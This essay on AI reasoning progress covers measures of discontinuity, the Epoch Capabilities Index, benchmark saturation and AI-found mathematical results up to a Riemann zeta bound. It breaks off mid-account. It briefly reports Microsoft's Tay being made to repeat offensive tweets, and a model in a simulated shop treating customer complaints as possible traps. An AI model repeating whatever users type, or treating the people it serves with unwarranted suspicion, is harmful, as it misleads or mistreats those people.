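# Qualitative leaps in AI reasoning and mathematics: the evidence of the past decade and how to anticipate the next leap

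## What would count as a qualitative leap?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models with extra training in answering people. The chatbots of 2016 tended to lose track of a conversation within a few exchanges. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

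Researchers disagree about how AI progressed between those two points. Some see a series of jumps, with abilities appearing unexpectedly when a new model comes out, while others see a steep but fairly steady climb that looks sudden mainly to people who check on it only occasionally. Which view is right affects how much warning people will have of the next advance. Part of the disagreement, though, arises because people use the word "jump" for at least three different events.

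### Three events that people call a jump

A *qualitative leap* occurs when a model can do a kind of task that earlier models could hardly do at all. Similarly, a child learning to ride a bicycle may improve her balance a little every afternoon for three weeks, and then one day ride to the end of the street. That is a qualitative leap even if her balance improved no faster that day than on any other.

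A *discontinuity* is a result well above the trend of past progress. Its size can be stated in years of progress at the earlier rate. If someone who saves 1,000 dollars a year inherits 5,000, she gains five years' worth of savings at once, and the next year she is back to saving 1,000. This measure comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts. Its example is computer chess, where ratings rose in one step in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress.

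A *trend break* is a lasting change in pace. If the saver gets a raise and starts putting away 2,000 dollars a year instead of 1,000, no single day's balance looks odd, but after ten years she has saved 20,000 dollars rather than 10,000. AI seems to have had such a break in 2024, when progress on an index kept by the research institute Epoch AI went from about 8 points a year to about 15.

Any of these can happen without the others, and new abilities are hard to measure in years of progress. If earlier progress was zero, the first success counts as infinitely many years of progress at once. AI Impacts therefore treats such firsts separately. Its example is the first scooter of a particular brand, which took the number of those scooters in the world from zero to one. The group also doubts that such firsts matter much on their own, because an important new ability should come with a jump in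 some broader measure that people already cared about, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This is a useful check against overexcitement, but it requires a broad measure with a long history, and for AI reasoning the history is short. Epoch AI advises caution in using its own index for dates before 2023.

### How developers train models, and how others measure them

Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the developer has the model predict each next *token* (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text and code, and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to improve its predictions. The result is a *base model*. Its *log-perplexity*, also called cross-entropy loss, measures how little probability it gives, on average, to the true next token in text it was not trained on, so lower is better. A model that always gave the true next token a probability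 of one in eight would have a log-perplexity of 3 bits, since 8 is 2 to the power of 3.

*Post-training* then shapes how the model uses what it has learned. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. A *reasoning model* has learned through reinforcement learning to write out long working before it answers. Epoch AI dates the first ones to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train and run a model. Developers use most of it for training, but a model also uses *test-time compute* when it works longer on a question or makes many attempts at it.

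A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the benchmark has *saturated* and can no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI puts the usual life of a benchmark at one to three years, but some saturate sooner. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on that tier in early 2026. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 88%. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 98%, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement.

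To follow progress across many such short lives, Epoch AI stitches benchmarks together into the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the idea, which is to place the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark on a single numerical scale. The statistics come from educational testing, where, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. In its simplest form the relation is an S-shaped curve:

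expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and a the steepness of the curve. Their values are the ones that together best fit the whole table of results.

Epoch AI set the scale of its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. A ten-point step should mean the same anywhere on the scale, although that equality comes from the statistical model rather than from a natural unit of capability. Scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI refits the curves to include new results. A highly specialised model can score low on the index despite being very good at its speciality, so a leap confined to mathematics might barely show.

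The other frequently cited measure is the *time horizon* of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. According to Faster, Please!'s *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?*, the time horizon grew from under an hour at the start of 2025 to more than a working day by the middle of 2026. When the ECI launched, five points on it corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, by Epoch AI's estimate.

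### The answer depends on the axes

If a developer trains a model with a hundred times the compute of its predecessor and the scores rise sharply, the result is a discontinuity when plotted against calendar time. Plotted against training compute, the new point may sit exactly on the old line. The French AI-safety centre CeSIA describes the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 this way, as large improvements that were not very surprising given the increase in scale and the better training techniques. Calling an ability *emergent* is a claim about the plot against compute. It means that performance is near chance in smaller models, rises above chance in larger ones, and could not have been predicted from the smaller models' scores.

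Log-perplexity can also serve as the horizontal axis. It reflects improvements in data and algorithms as well as compute, so the chart shows whether an ability appears abruptly while text prediction improves smoothly. But log-perplexity describes the base model. Post-training and test-time compute can transform what a model does without improving its prediction of ordinary text, and such a change appears on this chart as a vertical line.

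Calendar time also has a flaw, because it records when companies chose to release their systems. Latent Space's *Claude Fable/Mythos 5.1* described OpenAI as talking about Astra again, ahead of its full launch, after a month of "self imposed pacing". Such a delay can make evenly spaced advances look clustered. Still, people need dates to prepare for, and most forecasts use calendar time.

The vertical axis probably makes more difference. Suppose an invented benchmark has a steepness of 0.2 in the formula above, and the best models gain a steady 14 ECI points a year, or ten points every eight or nine months. While the models are still far below the benchmark's difficulty, a ten-point gain raises their score from about 1% to 5%, and hardly anybody notices. In the middle of the curve, the same gain raises it from 27% to 73%.

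Real results can diverge even more. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, compares Astra with the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments that a model has to work out for itself, Sol scores 17.8% and Astra 99.9%. (OpenAI ran Astra with two settings changed to match real use more closely, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.) Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation called the result a "meaningful step change". But the two models score 60.9 and 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a number of tests and is included in the same announcement. On the ECI they are about eight points apart, which is a bit more than half a year of progress at the usual pace.

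The scale of the axis also affects whether progress looks like a leap. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes its growth roughly a straight line. The same series plotted in hours (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) curves sharply upward.

A leap can also be judged by its practical consequences, which most people care about more than any score and which often have thresholds. An assistant that does nine-tenths of a job saves a person some time, while one that does all of it means that person is no longer needed for the job. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the ECI in November 2026, yet Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, expected that for most everyday purposes it would not be appreciably better than Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. He made an exception for very hard or long tasks, and noted that it had solved two open problems in theoretical physics. That month, Epoch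 AI tried Fable 5.2 and five other models on its own staff's work. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard it sets for employees.

### Measuring a discontinuity in years

Once the axes and the earlier trend are settled, the size of a discontinuity is simple arithmetic:

discontinuity in years = (observed value − trend value on that date) / yearly rate of progress

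AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a study of past technologies, measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In its example, progress had been running at two units a year, the last data point was 600 units five years ago, and a new development now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years.

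Epoch AI found that the record ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, compared with 169 for the previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, the five-point gain equals a little over four months of progress. Part of that gain was expected because time had passed since the previous record.

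Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Online Tech Tips, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2, a coding model*, 2026). Astra came out in early September, and OpenAI's announcement already compares it with Claude Fable 5.1, which launched on 1 September (Smol AI, 2026). Fable 5.2 therefore followed Astra by about 0.18 years. Subtracting that from 0.36 years leaves 0.18, so Fable 5.2 was roughly two months ahead of the pace expected since Astra.

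Measured against the trend line the gap is larger, because Astra was above the line already.

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend on that date | Excess in points | Excess in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | early September 2026 | 169 | about 165.4 | 3.6 | 0.26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | 6.1 | 0.44 |

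By this reckoning, the discontinuity in November was about five months, of which Astra had contributed about three. This estimate is not very reliable. The upper end of Epoch AI's 90% prediction range for that date is about 173.9, which puts Fable 5.2 right at the edge of what the old trend allowed, and individual scores are uncertain by around three points either way. Epoch AI also fitted the trend line to data from before September, then moved the index to a new statistical method on 4 November, so the score of 174 and the line come from different versions of the scale. The step from 169 to 174 is more reliable because both numbers appeared in the same bulletin.

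The choice of rate also matters. Epoch AI found a rate of only 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, and at that rate the same five-point step would represent ten months of progress. AI Impacts researchers choose the rate using their judgement and a few rules of thumb. One surprising result does not change the expected rate, but after two in a row they start a new, faster trend. Astra and Fable 5.2 are two such results in a row, but we need results from later models to tell whether they belong to a small discontinuity or the beginning of a trend break.

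For its historical cases, AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it equals at least ten years of progress and large if it equals at least a hundred. Neither threshold is much use for the ECI. At 14 points a year, ten years of progress would be 140 points, but only 120 points separate Fable 5.2 from the weakest model on Epoch AI's list, a small open model from April 2023. AI is advancing so fast that a discontinuity of even one year would be a serious event.

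### Why it matters which one it is

Fast progress can still be anticipated if it is steady. In November 2025 the ECI record stood at 153. Adding a year's progress at 14 points would have given a forecast of 167 for November 2026, half a year behind actual progress. Companies and governments can plan around an error of that size. CeSIA likewise thinks regulation is comparatively easier, though not easy, when progress is fast but continuous. A jump equal to several years of progress would remove most of the time to prepare. AI Impacts connects large discontinuities with the possibility that one party gains a decisive strategic advantage, or that a single deployment matters more than everything before it.

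However, a steady index only helps forecasters predict the index itself. A forecaster who had predicted 174 exactly would not have known from that number which theorems the model could prove or which jobs it could finish without help. Similarly, in the bicycle example, a parent with a perfect chart of the child's balance still needs to know how much balance riding takes.

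## How have chatbots' reasoning abilities changed since 2016?

In 2015, two Google researchers, Vinyals and Le, trained a neural network on conversations to reply by predicting the next sentence (*A Neural Conversational Model*). They trained one version on chat logs from an IT helpdesk and another on film subtitles. Most earlier chatbots relied on hand-written rules. According to the survey *The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents* (2018), theirs was the first conversation model to learn the whole task from examples.

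The helpdesk version could sometimes talk a user through a connection fault. The subtitle version answered correctly that a cat has four legs and cannot fly, but it also said that a spider has three legs and that ten minus two is seventy-two. It said it was a lawyer when asked about its job, then said it was a doctor when the researchers asked what it did. Its perplexity on unseen subtitles was 17, meaning that predicting each next word was about as uncertain as choosing among 17 equally likely words. An older method, which counts how often short runs of words occur, had a higher (worse) perplexity of 28.

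Vinyals and Le did not expect such a model to solve conversation. They argued that people talk to exchange information over the longer term, which predicting the next step does not capture. They were partly right, since later chatbots get extra training in how to converse. But most of their abilities came from the same kind of prediction, applied to far more text.

The best-known chatbot of 2016 was Microsoft's Tay, which posted on Twitter. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that the company launched Tay on a Wednesday in March and was apologising for its tweets by Friday. Part of the cause, according to Neowin's *Microsoft*, was that users could tell Tay to repeat whatever they typed. This was a failure of safeguards more than of reasoning, but it shows how little the program could judge what it was posting.

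Researchers already had a test for the common sense that these programs lacked. A *Winograd schema* is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which one changed word alters what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. Guessing gets half the answers right, and people get nearly all of them. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that no program did much better than guessing at a contest in 2016. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score, 57.1%, to 2018. Scores then reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November.

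The programs behind the 2019 scores were pretrained language models with some further training on pronoun questions. Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom built the test, concluded that passing it did not amount to common sense. Scores can evidently rise sharply without a matching increase in what the programs are good for. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis that the test would attract clever tricks for one narrow task. The researcher Ed Hovy guessed that a smart graduate student could crack it, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

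### From paragraphs to conversation, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI's GPT-2 also came out in 2019. In an essay on its progress in pretraining, OpenAI describes GPT-2 as arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs. A user typed an opening and the model continued it in a similar style. Over a page or two, the text tended to wander or contradict itself, and users had no reliable way to make the model do a particular task.

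GPT-3 (2020) could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, it would usually translate the fourth. The Winograd systems of the year before had needed further training for their one task, whereas a GPT-3 user could set up a new task in a minute without changing the model. GPT-3's typical failure was to treat a question as text to continue, for instance by adding more questions.

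ChatGPT, released in November 2022, let people simply ask for what they wanted. It was built on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI credits with fluent conversation, and it could answer a follow-up question or rewrite its last answer in a different tone. It also made up facts and references, and stated them as confidently as everything else. OpenAI's 2026 retrospective essay lists one main ability for each model, which probably makes the steps look more distinct than they felt to users at the time.

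GPT-3.5 did only slightly better than guessing on hard science questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four answer choices. Experts who checked the questions answered them correctly, while at most one in three non-experts did. Random guessing would average 25%, give or take about three points. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists GPT-3.5 at 30.6%.

### Working through a problem, 2023 to 2025

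GPT-4 (2023) was good at *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Users could give it a problem with several parts and get a sensible attempt at each. If it made an early mistake, however, it often carried it through to a confident conclusion. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o, a later model in the same line, scored 50.3% on GPQA Diamond, and the November version scored 53.8%. The July edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 had the longest run of any model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the capabilities of the best models hardly improved for a while after its release.

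Scores on GPQA Diamond started rising again with the first reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 scored 73.2%, and its successor o3 scored 84.1%. The gain came partly from longer working and partly from improvements in the underlying models. Vals AI also ran some models both with and without longer working. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.4% without it and 75.3% with it, a much smaller gain than the one from GPT-4o to o1. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 79.5% without it, which is higher than o1's score with it.

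Reasoning models still failed on specialised questions and were overconfident in their answers. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* presents a test that the company and the Center for AI Safety built because models had become too good at GPQA and similar exams. Nearly a thousand experts contributed questions. *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) gives the example of one that requires translating ancient Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone. In the benchmark's early 2025 paper, o1 scored about 8%.

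The title of Riemer and Peter's January 2026 article was soon out of date. By the summer, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. Tools such as web search help on questions about obscure facts, so better reasoning does not explain all of the rise from 8%. Scale AI cautioned from the start that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research independently.

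### Agents, 2025 and 2026

An *agent* is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as running a command or pressing a button, and uses the result to choose the next one. With agents, users could hand over a whole job instead of asking a question. Early agents often got stuck. Anthropic's older models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even with extra software to help them, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 finished it from the screen images with minimal help.

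By November 2026, chatbots were taking on much larger jobs. An Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for a prototype operating system. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model coordinated more than a thousand copies working for eight days, and the resulting system starts up on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and an installer.

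The ARC-AGI tests give a more controlled picture. The first two versions consist of puzzles on coloured grids, where the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games in which the player also has to work out the goal. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, the blogger ddxgz expected low scores that spring but was still surprised by GPT-5.5's 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7's 0.18%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, then recorded 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and 99.95% for GPT-6 Astra on 2 September.

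Much of the last step depended on the *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it writes down, and 99.9% in a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. According to Zvi, Fable 5.2 later reached 79% in the standard harness. If the July scores also came from the standard harness, as seems likely, the like-for-like record rose from 8% to 30%, 63% and then 79% in four months. That is an extremely fast rise, but it went through intermediate scores rather than happening in a single jump.

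ARC Prize called Astra a step change because of its efficiency as well as its headline score. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and counted how many actions they took to finish each level. It expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even on games it could solve. With the fuller harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a leading model that has worked out a game's mechanics generally plays it about as efficiently as a human. This might help explain why some models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 have very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3, while Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. Different harnesses may account for part of the gap on ARC-AGI-3.

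The typical failures of these agents are harder to describe than earlier chatbots' mistakes. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, the entrepreneurship professor Ethan Mollick describes having Fable 5.2 find an open research question, get the data and write the paper. He judged the result better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but it was 182 pages long because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. In a simulated shop called Vending-Bench, Zvi reports, Fable 5.2 paid 40% more for its stock and treated customer complaints as possible traps. In July, Epoch AI found that models had trouble getting better at a complex board game by playing it.

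### Why no test covers the decade

Benchmarks wear out too quickly to follow chatbots from 2016 to 2026.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 57.1% (2018) | 90.1% (November 2019) |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.6% (GPT-3.5) | 95.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, February 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 8% (o1, early 2025) | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
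| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.4% (GPT-5.5, spring 2026) | 100% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how far this has gone. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best model on a test and compare it with the uncertainty in that gap:

saturation index = e^(−(gap / standard error)²)

The index is near 1 when the leading models' scores are indistinguishable. On GPQA Diamond, the gap between them is 1.5 points, and the formula, which is deliberately cautious about small tests, gives a standard error of about 8.4 points, so the index is 0.97. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks in the study were in that range. Keeping the questions private did not seem to keep the index low. In February 2026, the study cited the original ARC-AGI as a test that had resisted saturation unusually well. In June, Claude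 Fable 5 scored 98.5% on it, and nine later entries on ARC Prize's leaderboard have exactly the same score.

Low scores can mislead as well. Akhtar and colleagues point out that the leading models may have similar scores because they have all stopped improving, in which case the test becomes informative again once a new type of model arrives. GPQA was of little use for comparing models at GPT-3.5's level but very useful two years later.

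This constant replacement of tests makes progress look more sudden than it may be. People write a new test when the old one becomes too easy, and they fill it with questions that current models get wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes an index that added 71 unpublished physics problems, on which the best model scored 11.6% and several solved none. Almost any model that later does well on a test like that will seem to have improved suddenly, because the test's writers chose a low starting point.

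The usual remedy is to link the tests together, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does with 41 of them. The links depend on models that took more than one test and scored somewhere in the middle, because scores near 0% or 100% are poor evidence of which model is better, as Epoch AI explains. Models had nearly reached the top score on Winograd schemas in 2019, and GPT-3.5 scored barely better than guessing on GPQA, so those two tests capture almost none of the progress from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Other exams fill part of the gap, but the links between tests are weaker for those years.

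Putting old and new tests on one scale also assumes that they measure roughly the same ability. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) drops that assumption and finds four abilities in the data. Models have passed every human group in the comparison on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts were still ahead on fluid intelligence. The older question-answering tests fall on a separate axis. If that is right, a smooth line on the combined index could be the average of several uneven lines. There is therefore decent evidence that general reasoning has progressed smoothly since about 2023, but only for the average across many tests. There is no good evidence for or against smooth progress from 2016 to 2022.

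### New abilities and more reliable ones

The clearest new ability of the decade probably came with GPT-3, which could learn a task from examples in the prompt. Earlier models needed retraining for each task. GPT-2's coherent paragraphs also look new compared with the one-line replies chatbots gave in 2015, though coherence comes in degrees and nobody measured it on a common scale.

ChatGPT mostly made an existing ability dependable. The 2015 model could sometimes hold a short conversation, and GPT-3.5 already had most of the abilities that impressed ChatGPT's users. The first reasoning models also improved on existing abilities, at least outside mathematics. GPT-4 could already work through a problem in steps, and GPT-4o answered half of the GPQA questions correctly, so o1's 73% was a large improvement in something models could already partly do. GPT-4 is harder to classify. Earlier models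 could also write out steps, but with GPT-4 the steps helped more often.

Agents blur the distinction because small errors compound over a long job. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it finishes a hundred-step job 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. A tiny improvement on each step can therefore look like a new ability to someone who needs the whole job done. The operating system may well be an example.

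Progress on ARC-AGI-3 is the best recent candidate for something more, since models went from failing almost completely to playing unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people. But the games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence.

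## How did AI get from school arithmetic to the Riemann hypothesis?

In October 2021, OpenAI gave some children aged nine to twelve a set of arithmetic word problems, such as working out the change after someone buys several things. The children got 60% right, and OpenAI's best system got 55% right on the same problems. That system was a version of GPT-3 with extra training. It wrote a hundred solutions to each problem, and a second model picked the most promising one. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 92% on the full test, called GSM8K, without a second model.

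MATH, a harder test from 2021, has 12,500 problems from secondary-school competitions in the United States. The first models tested on it scored below 7%. A few people also took it, including a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics and scored about 40%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in 2022, and OpenAI's o1 scored around 95% in 2024.

Both tests require only a final answer, whereas the International Mathematical Olympiad requires proofs. Contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six and finished one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them. A year later, general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI each solved five problems.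 They were given the problems in ordinary English, worked within the time limit, and scored exactly enough for gold.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this advance, which looked sudden, was mostly expected. The problems the models solved were rated between 5 and 25 on a scale of olympiad difficulty. Google had already announced in May that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30, from that year's American olympiad. Neither company's models solved the sixth problem, which was much harder than the rest.

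### How fast did FrontierMath scores rise?

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. The main part, Tiers 1–3, originally had 300 problems. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) explains that a model can run Python code while it works and that it gets one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise.

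To compare AI with people, Epoch AI ran a competition at MIT for about forty strong undergraduates and specialists. They worked in eight teams, with internet access and four and a half hours to answer 23 questions. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini answered more questions correctly than the average team, but fewer than the eight teams did between them.

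Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a best score of 2% in late 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives 94% by September 2026. The score rose 39 percentage points in 2025 and 53 in 2026, but a point represents more improvement near the ends of the S-shaped curve than in the middle.

The *log-odds* of a score p correct for this:

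log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower scores have negative log-odds. In the simple formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the log-odds equal a(C − D), so they rise steadily when capability C does. A score of 40.7% has log-odds of about −0.4 and a score of 94% has log-odds of about 2.8, so the gain in 2026 was about 3.1 units. The gain in 2025 depends heavily on the score at the start of that year.

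| Score at the start of 2025 | Log-odds | Gain in 2025 | Gain in 2026, to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | −3.9 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| About 10%, the public version of o3 | −2.2 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 24%, o3 as OpenAI announced it | −1.2 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

If 2025 starts at 2%, progress looks steady, although eight months of 2026 brought as much gain as all of 2025. If it starts at 24%, 2025 looks slow and 2026 looks like a leap. The difference comes entirely from o3, which OpenAI announced in late December 2024 and released the following April. The announced score raised the starting point by 2.7 units. That score came from OpenAI's own test run, and the released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. I would not put much weight on any calendar-year comparison that changes this much when one announcement moves by two weeks.

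The test also changed in June 2026, when Epoch AI published a second version after an audit that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems and five removed ones in the main part. All the models score higher on the new version, but they rank in a similar order. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 that month. The 94% therefore comes from the new version, and presumably from Tiers 1–3, since the best score on Tier 4 was already 98%. The 2% and the 40.7% come from the old version.

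A rough calculation puts a limit on how much these errors matter. If nobody could have got any of the 128 faulty problems right, the highest possible score on the old version was about 57%, and a model that scored 40.7% solved 71% of the sound problems. Measured from 71%, the gain in 2026 is only 1.9 units. Some of the faulty problems could probably still be answered correctly, so the real gain is likely between 1.9 and 3.1 units.

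OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of its problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The model also solved one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that gave it a shortcut. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

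### Two conjectures with counterexamples

The FrontierMath questions in these four tiers all have known answers, unlike *open problems*, which nobody has solved. In early 2026, a mathematician on Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, apparently Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, said he always asked models for ideas about open problems and that the ideas were "almost always sort of nonsense".

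On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture made by Paul Erdős in 1946. Put n points on a flat surface and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. As OpenAI (2026) explains, a row of points gives n − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős knew that a suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more:

n^(1 + C / log log n)

Here C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Because δ does not shrink as n grows, even a small value refutes the conjecture. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

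Erdős's grid is connected with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more elaborate number systems whose symmetries produce more unit distances. Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew the tools it used to show that these systems exist, but the link to points on a plane was unexpected.

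People contributed very little to the original proof. OpenAI was testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems, without special proof-search software. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result, and the paper has no human author. Outside mathematicians also checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes Litt as calling the proof the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself".

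The models were still unreliable on research questions. In June, the second round of a test called First Proof gave them ten questions from mathematicians' current research. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that the best model got six or seven basically right.

The *Jacobian conjecture* was disproved in July. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a set of numbers, such as x, y and z, into another set of the same size. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or squeezes space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never flattens anything, and mathematicians conjectured that another polynomial map could always undo it.

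Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a three-dimensional map for which this is false. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had prompted the question, and the model was working on it on 19 July, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The map is short enough that Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* could verify it with a little computer algebra code. On 20 July, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) published *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, which checks the result in Isabelle, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Others did the same in Lean, a similar language. Unlike the model behind the May result, Fable 5 was already publicly available.

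A counterexample of this kind is hard to find but easy to check, which probably suits AI well. A model can try many candidates and quickly rule out the ones that fail.

### The zeta function and a fluid that breaks down

The Riemann zeta function equals zero at infinitely many points, and their positions determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had gradually proved that at least 41.6% of them do. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

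The result was a by-product of an attempt at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none of them worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. He mostly sent encouragement, such as "keep going". The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output.

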